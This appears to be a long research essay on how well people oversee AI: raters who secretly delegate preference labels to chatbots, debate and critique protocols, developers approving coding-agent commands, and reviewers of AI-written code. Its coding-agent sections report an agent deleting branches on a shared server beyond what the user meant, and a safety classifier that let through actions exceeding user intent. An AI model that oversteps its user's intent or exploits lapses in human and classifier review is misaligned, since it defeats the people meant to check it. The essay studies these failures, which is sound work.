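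Disabling copying also removes one of the best ways to find workers who use a model anyway. Asking them is a poor substitute, because of 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in text from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted using it.

The AI-written summaries also kept more of the abstract's important keywords than the human-written ones (40% against 31%). A client who checked only the quality of the summaries would therefore have tended to prefer the workers who used AI.

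### What newer studies found

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of about 50 people on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. The MTurk figure may be a poor guide to ordinary workers, since 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses and may have been working together.

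A larger study supports the 8% figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. It found that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them.

On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 people for suspected AI use, and none of another 50 whom they had asked not to use AI. The request may have worked, but the difference could be chance. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of the responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Some participants also appear to have tampered with the script that recorded their typing.

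The best evidence comes from workers' ChatGPT histories rather than from detectors or confessions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the histories of 408 Prolific workers by time with 712,930 tasks the workers had done since December 2022. ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer in 1% of the tasks, although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the cases.

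The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The 1% is compatible with the 8% and 9% because those figures come from a few studies with open-ended questions, while the 1% covers everything the workers did.

About half of the AI-assisted tasks involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, so people don't use AI only for writing, but Prolific's own AI detector checks only open-ended answers. Clients approved 99.6% of the assisted tasks for payment, almost exactly the same share as for the other tasks. They also approved all 60 assisted tasks in which the instructions had clearly banned AI. Researchers often admit only workers with high approval rates, and Xu and Malkin required a rate above 98% on both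 platforms. Such a requirement will exclude hardly anyone for using a chatbot.

Software agents that complete whole studies without a person seem to be a smaller problem. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific's respondents passed a video check, compared with 17% of agents. Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*, also questions whether agents are as widespread as people fear. He has an interest in saying this because he runs Prolific, but these figures support him.

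### Inside the data-labelling firms

AI companies often get their ratings through specialist firms. The evidence that raters at these firms use language models comes from leaked documents and interviews, not measured rates. According to Futurism, internal documents from one such firm, Scale AI, describe a project to train Google's AI between March 2023 and April 2024. Contractors flooded the project with spam, including gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes", and in many cases still got paid.

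In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

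Other contractors look for raters who use AI. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and tells them not to explain their suspicions, because that would teach people what to hide. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The first two signs can reveal a generated critique, but they don't apply when a rater only clicks a choice. Speed may not help much either. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the people suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be due to chance.

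Automated checking might even make matters worse. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people were more likely to use outside tools, including language models, when they knew an AI would judge their work.

Some raters skip the reading without using a chatbot. One who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer.

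### What random clicks cost

Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, and a share u of comparisons gets a random click, which is right half the time. The overall accuracy is

0.75(1 − u) + 0.5u = 0.75 − 0.25u

If u is 0.33, the lower estimate from 2023, accuracy falls to about 67%. If u is 0.08, accuracy is 73%, and if u is 0.01, accuracy barely changes.

A company can make up for random clicking by buying more ratings, provided that raters make their mistakes independently. The majority choice of five careful raters is right about 90% of the time. If a third of all clicks are random, it takes 13 raters to do as well. Random clicks also make models look more alike in tests. If careful raters prefer a new model's answers 60% of the time, the same share of random clicks lowers the measured figure to 57%.

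Random clicks degrade the reward model in a similar way. If careful raters would choose the better of two answers 75% of the time, the model should score that answer 1.1 higher than the other. When a third of the clicks are random, the gap shrinks to about 0.7, but the better answer still scores higher.

Careless people may not click at random, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts.

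### Why delegated clicks are worse

Now suppose the raters who don't read the comparisons all ask the same chatbot, and it always gives the same answer to the same comparison. If the chatbot is also right 75% of the time, each rating is on average as accurate as before, so a spot check against known answers would find nothing wrong.

The trouble appears when the company combines the ratings. On a comparison that the chatbot gets wrong, every delegated vote goes to the worse answer, and the better one gets votes only from careful raters:

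share of votes for the better answer = 0.75(1 − u)

This falls below half when u exceeds one third. When u is 46%, the upper estimate from 2023, it is about 40%. Hiring more raters won't help, because the majority will almost always match the chatbot's choice, whether or not that choice is right. If 46% of the clicks were random instead, the better answer would still get about 63% of the votes, and a large enough group would nearly always choose it.

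Delegation is harmful even when fewer than a third of raters do it. If 20% of raters delegate (u = 0.2), the better answer gets 60% of the votes where the chatbot is wrong and 80% where it is right, instead of 75% in both cases. The reward model learns that pattern, and collecting more ratings only makes it learn the pattern more precisely.

The chatbot's mistakes may also match those of the model under training. If both produce the same false claim, raters who use the chatbot will submit ratings that favor the answer containing it, the reward model will learn to score that answer highly, and training will make the claim more common. A careful human rater might have caught the error and prevented this.

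Raters may use different chatbots or prompt them differently, which would make their errors less uniform than in this calculation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large set of preference ratings was made, found strong biases that differed between language models, so the biases of a mixture of chatbots might partly cancel out. But Xu and Malkin found in their survey that model-written answers tend to resemble one another, and the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues found the same for summaries.

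Using AI for ratings is sometimes reasonable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes language models as more reliable than human raters on mathematics and code. In its comparison, agreement rates were 63–75% for models alone, 76–81% for people alone, and 84–93% for models with human guidance and relevant examples. But the researchers knew which ratings came from a model and could correct for that. A company whose raters secretly use a chatbot can't tell which ratings lack the human judgement it paid for, and it could have got those ratings directly from the chatbot for less money.

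The attempt to block copying on MTurk failed, but replacing some delegated answers with obvious rubbish could still be an improvement for a company that collects ratings. Useless answers are easy to recognise and throw away, and random clicks largely cancel out.

### Debate needs a judge who reads both sides

Some scalable oversight methods are meant to make the rater's job easier. In a debate, the human judge doesn't have to work out the right answer alone, but must still read both sides' arguments and notice when one refutes the other. The method also assumes the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

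In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers limited each debater to three turns of 100 words to hold the participants' attention, so a whole debate was at most 600 words long. Judging a debate about a long computer program would take far more effort.

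The gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges began below 50%. If they had ignored the debate and guessed the second time, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The five human experiments averaged about 100 judges each, and a group of that size would reach 57.6% about 7% of the time by guessing alone. But a judge who skipped the debate would probably have repeated the first answer instead of guessing again. Judges who felt very confident afterwards were also right more often, which suggests that at least some of them learned something from reading.

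A judge could also paste the debate into a chatbot. Carro and colleagues tested language models as judges, and in most settings debate gave them no comparable benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both were still more accurate than the people, so delegating would have produced better verdicts here, but a human would no longer be checking the AI.

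In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did much more to make judges read. They recruited judges through Prolific to follow AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Judges had to wait a minimum time on each turn and mark it as read before continuing, and could give a verdict only at the end. A correct verdict earned a 50-cent bonus. Even so, the researchers excluded 31 of the 400 judges, about 8%, for failing questions about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

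Some of those 31 may have been fast readers, but a labelling project that doesn't control the pace could easily have a larger share of inattentive judges. The judges who remained after the exclusions had probably read the debate, and even they tended to favour whichever side used manipulative rhetoric. Forcing judges to read therefore solves the problem of inattention but not that of manipulation.

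Other experiments have had mixed results on whether debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, especially if they already accepted the scientific consensus. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked whether sentences were factually correct, with several kinds of AI help. Debate made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the study suggests that raters may have ignored it. That would explain the result well, since raters who read the arguments should sometimes have been persuaded by them, rightly or wrongly.

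### AI-written critiques can replace the reading

A critique is a model's list of possible flaws in an answer. The method relies on the judge reading the critique and then checking the answer to see whether each flaw is real. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had AI critiques.

That is a large improvement, but a judge could get the same count by copying every item from the critique without opening the summary. Adding a false criticism to the critique would help to distinguish checking from copying, because a judge who accepts it either didn't check or checked badly.

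*Human-AI Complementarity* offers something close to that test. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. At least some of them therefore showed automation bias, relying too heavily on a direct verdict, even though raters may have ignored the debates.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) compares people who assessed only an AI's answers with people who assessed the AI's critiques of those answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the AI's answers were right 46% of the time. The people who assessed the answers were right 53% of the time, and those who assessed the critiques were right 56%.

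People often worked faster as well. On an English test with a larger model, they took about 22 minutes to answer on their own and 15 to assess critiques, even though assessing critiques involved more text. The critiques may have pointed people straight to the difficult part, or people may have read the critique and skipped the rest. Their accuracy supports the first explanation, but a person can also score well by trusting a critique that happens to be right.

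## Developers who approve a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading files, writing code and running commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, shows a permission prompt before changing a file or running a command, and the user either signs off on the action or refuses it. A developer who carelessly approves a command may lose files within seconds, whereas a company can still discard a careless rating weeks later if it has not yet trained a model on it.

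Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mistake that an approval prompt should stop. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A user who reads such a command has a good chance of catching the mistake because they know what they meant.

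Other commands are harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show the command but not its effect on the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in setup.py. To check what it does, the user would have to read that file as well as the prompt.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time.

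The 97% covers only the commands that users are still asked about. Some users also approve commands before the agent writes them. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

People have good reasons to read plans more closely than approval prompts. A plan arrives before the work begins, while prompts keep interrupting it. One developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A plan also contains more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users approve, far above a bare one-line command.

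The two rates alone don't prove that people read plans more closely, though. If 3% of commands and 39% of plans deserved rejection, someone who read everything perfectly would reject them at exactly these rates. This is quite possible, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with. Suppose a plan contains ten decisions and the user disagrees with each one 5% of the time. Then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of plans would contain something the user wants to change.

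Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and a plan could reveal either problem. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users may read plans more closely and also find more to reject in them. Researchers could help separate these two effects by planting flaws in some plans.

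### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also tried the same commands in auto mode, where a language model classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier bases each decision on the user's messages and the agent's commands. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%).

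Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

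If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16. They caught only six, which would rarely happen by chance, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too. A company that uses people as a backup for an automated filter should therefore expect them to do worse on the dangerous commands the filter misses than on dangerous commands in general.

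A high catch rate would mean little if the classifier blocked nearly everything. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. But it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. With so few examples, the true share could be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Careful users can judge this better because they know what they agreed to. Anthropic described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems.

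### How many testers read the command

The planted-error formula gives a minimum for the share of testers who inspected the command. It needs f, the chance that someone refuses a command without looking. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts, but real users reject 3%, so 0.03 is a reasonable guess. If everyone who looked also refused (d = 1), then

r = (0.136 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 0.11

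So at least about 11% of the testers looked, or 9% allowing for sampling error. If nobody ever refused a command without looking, the minimum would be 13.6%.

The true share of testers who looked at the command could be far higher. It would be about 23% if those who looked refused the command half the time, and 48% if they refused it a quarter of the time. A developer who reads a clearly dangerous command should usually recognise the danger, but because this was a test environment, some may have recognised it and clicked "allow" anyway, since they had nothing to lose.

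The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under the same assumptions, the minimum share of testers who looked falls from about 14% to 2%. Fatigue is a likely cause, but someone who has approved 50 harmless commands also has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

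Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's result suggests. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The 48% would be consistent with Anthropic's result if people who read carefully refused the dangerous command only a quarter of the time, but some people probably also overstate how much they read.

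In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. One type was enough to count, so the figure doesn't measure the share of prompts that go unread. The share of developers for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful with its commands. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and this difference could be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards is a poor substitute for reading the approval prompt, because a command can delete a database or send out a password without leaving a trace in the code.

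Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents more may both hear of more problems and grow more relaxed, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents.

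Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 survey submissions. One discarded submission included an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", so the sender had apparently pasted in a chatbot's reply without reading it.

### Prompts that people do read

People without software training did much better in an experiment with fewer, plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

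In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 60% of the actions that went too far and 6% of those the task required. To allow for people who refuse without looking, we can subtract the second rate from the first, which means they inspected at least 54% of the actions. The true share may be higher, because some people who read a prompt may have been happy to let the assistant do more than they had asked. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

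Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, including any money or recipient involved, and participants spent about eight seconds on each. They had only 18 prompts to answer and no other work to do, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task. Any of these differences could explain why Yan's participants read more.

### What Anthropic's figures leave open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent work longer without interruption. It published the planted-command study to explain why auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they happened to be ones the classifier is good at catching.

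The testers were also not working on their own code and risked nothing by approving a bad command, which may have made them more careless than developers at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that neither effect is likely to reverse the result, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of what developers catch on their own projects.

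Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison supports auto mode only weakly, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people manually review agent actions that change important live systems. If users follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

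The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about 0.06% of all manual sessions and 0.07% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so its figures can't show which mode causes less harm overall.

Making auto mode the default reduces unread approval mainly by asking users for fewer approvals. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts. Users may take those prompts more seriously because they come after a sign of trouble.

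### Twice as many code reviews per person

Developers also approve the code that agents write. They usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared project. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

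The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

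| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Among the pull requests that people reviewed, the share they approved without a comment rose from just over half to about 70%. A reviewer who approves silently may have read a good change and had nothing to add. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals doubled. This suggests that reviewers had time for only a few detailed reviews and handled the extra load with quick approvals. Alternatively, the AI reviewers may have started pointing out the minor problems that people used to mention.

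Almost a third of the pull requests received no human review. Towards the end of the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. Automatic approval is riskier than having someone read the changes, but more honest than having someone approve them unread, because it doesn't mislead anyone about who checked the code.

Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code without checking it. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more comments, though some of the extra time was probably spent waiting rather than reading. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code, but He and colleagues found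 no difference in the number of rounds.

### Code that nobody else reviewed

Figures for unreviewed code are much higher in public projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review. But many of these came from projects that may rarely review anything. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review.

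Many of the recorded reviews came from other AI systems. A person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human reviewers' comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on other people's code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person and an AI together had no review or comment from anyone else. The person who submitted the code may still have read every line, which would be a real check because they didn't write all of it, but they may also have been keen to finish the task.

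In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that agents' code received either more or less independent review than people's code, depending only on whether that person was counted as a reviewer. They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for people's pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. In contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that human review declined over much the same period, but it covered a single company that was pushing for more output.

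Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of merged changes that had no detected AI use. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. A few contributors who merge a lot of AI-written code with little review may therefore account for most of the gap.

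By mid-2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-written code as in early 2024. Regular contributors were by then typically submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so they may be putting in as much effort as they used to, spread over far more code.

A model can also do some of the reading in a review that is recorded as human. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. As with the conference reviewers, the AI may have helped them read the work or read it in their place.

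### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues looked for a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers. They followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code repeatedly during 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, because people with good reason for their trust would keep reading as closely. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents' code may have improved, since all four main agents were updated that year. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so the later ones were probably not much simpler. Approval of human-written code in the same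 projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Neither fact rules out better code as the explanation. A test with planted defects would, because a reviewer who still reads closely should catch as many in December as in January.

### Whether more changes had to be undone

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if reviewers were missing more defects. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

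This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much. But reversals are a rough measure, because developers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and some defects take longer to surface than the study lasted. Someone also has to notice a defect before the change can be reversed, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

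## Experiments on whether people check an AI's answers

In an experiment, researchers know every error because they planted it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, so they can count the ones people miss. A software company can't count the defects its reviewers missed until somebody finds them. Researchers can also vary one condition, such as pay, and see whether people catch more errors.

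### When flagging an error means correcting it

In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people each checked ten figures against tables from companies' emissions reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written the wrong ones themselves to imitate mistakes that language models commonly make. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

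Half of the participants had to type in a correction for each figure they flagged. They missed more errors than those who only had to click, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, time spent and other factors. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object, but there is little sign that it made them look less closely. Some may have discovered that the AI's figure was correct while searching for the right one.

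Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but they did not do clearly better than the rest. They may have thought they were unlikely to get the bonus, or already been doing their best. Whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were still more accurate overall.

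In a Lancaster University experiment, described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, participants classified images with the help of guidance that was right only half the time. Those with a positive view of AI did worse than the others, but only when the researchers had said the guidance came from an AI. This is evidence against the idea that sceptics did better simply because they are more careful people.

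People checking the emissions tables also caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. People couldn't know which type of error was coming, so the share who checked should have been similar for all three. Most participants therefore probably did check, and missed the rule violations because they couldn't recognise them. In another table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it, because seeing that it was right required knowing two different ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

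Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each table, whether or not they judged it correctly. Review times can reveal who approves work within seconds, but here they couldn't be used to identify the people who missed errors.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments at the Wharton School with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven short puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people think of ten.

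Most participants could open a chat with GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It added a short explanation to every answer.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. When participants opened the chat and the AI was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time. But they opened the chat for only about half of the puzzles, so they followed the AI's answer on about 42% of all the puzzles it got wrong.

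The 80% also includes people who would have given the same wrong answer by themselves. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to an AI that was wrong solved 31.5%. If the AI affected only the people who opened the chat, opening it lowered their chance of solving the puzzle by

(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

where 0.528 is the share of these puzzles for which they opened it. The AI's wrong answer therefore cost people a right answer in roughly a quarter of the cases where they asked for help. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

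Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender, but a person's final answer doesn't show how closely they checked the AI's. Someone may have worked on the puzzle, arrived at ten cents, and taken the AI's explanation as confirmation.

Using the AI also helped on average, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. They could have done better by checking its answers, but they had little sense that they needed to. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without the AI.

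### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered people's accuracy when they worked alone from 47% to 33%. But those who opened the chat followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). Lack of time may still stop people from reading long documents, which take far more than 30 seconds to read.

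The third experiment, with 450 people, combined pay and feedback. One group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these participants opened the chat and the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

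| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the available AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Pay and feedback made people much better at the puzzles overall. A faulty AI still reduced their accuracy, by 18.7 points compared with 11.7 before, though that difference could be chance. Some of the extra rejections may therefore have come from people solving the puzzle themselves rather than from a new habit of checking the AI.

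The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback, because the same group got both. Feedback is the more likely cause, since the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* failed, but that bonus went only to the top tenth, while Shaw and Nave paid for every correct answer. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory, because somebody has to know the right answer, and a reviewer who approves a faulty document may never find out.

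### Teachers who left a harsh grade in place

Many people found the emissions tables and the puzzles difficult, so some participants may have checked and still not known the answer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) largely avoided that problem in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and each of its five answers already marked right or wrong.

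Each teacher saw an exercise that had been given the wrong grade. It had either four right answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, chosen at random, and then asked what grade the student should get.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. They corrected slightly more than half of the error when they were told the grade came from a colleague, and slightly less than half when they were told it came from an AI. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference (1.93 points off for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI).

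Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the AI label increased the average error remaining in harsh grades by 22%. That estimate is adjusted for the teachers' age, education, subject and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 36%. These figures describe the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who missed it.

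Megalokonomou attributes the difference between harsh and generous grades to people reading strictness as competence. The teachers' ratings support this only weakly. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh, and they gave these ratings only after grading. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

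Any teacher who read the marks could work out the fair grade, so the label's effect can't be due to the grade being too hard to work out. Some teachers may instead have noticed that the grade was too low and deferred to the AI. Others may have read the marks less carefully because they assumed the AI had added them up properly.

### What a warning changes

Researchers at Boston University tested whether warnings make people check ChatGPT's answers. According to Scientific American, they told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks. The warning about summaries led more students to check them. Few students checked the mathematics answers, and the warning about those made no clear difference.

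Some students said they already trusted the AI's mathematics, and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking. Their trust may have been partly justified, since chatbots have become very good at mathematics. Checking mathematics also differs from checking a summary, because a student can compare a summary with its source but may have to solve a mathematics problem again to check the answer.

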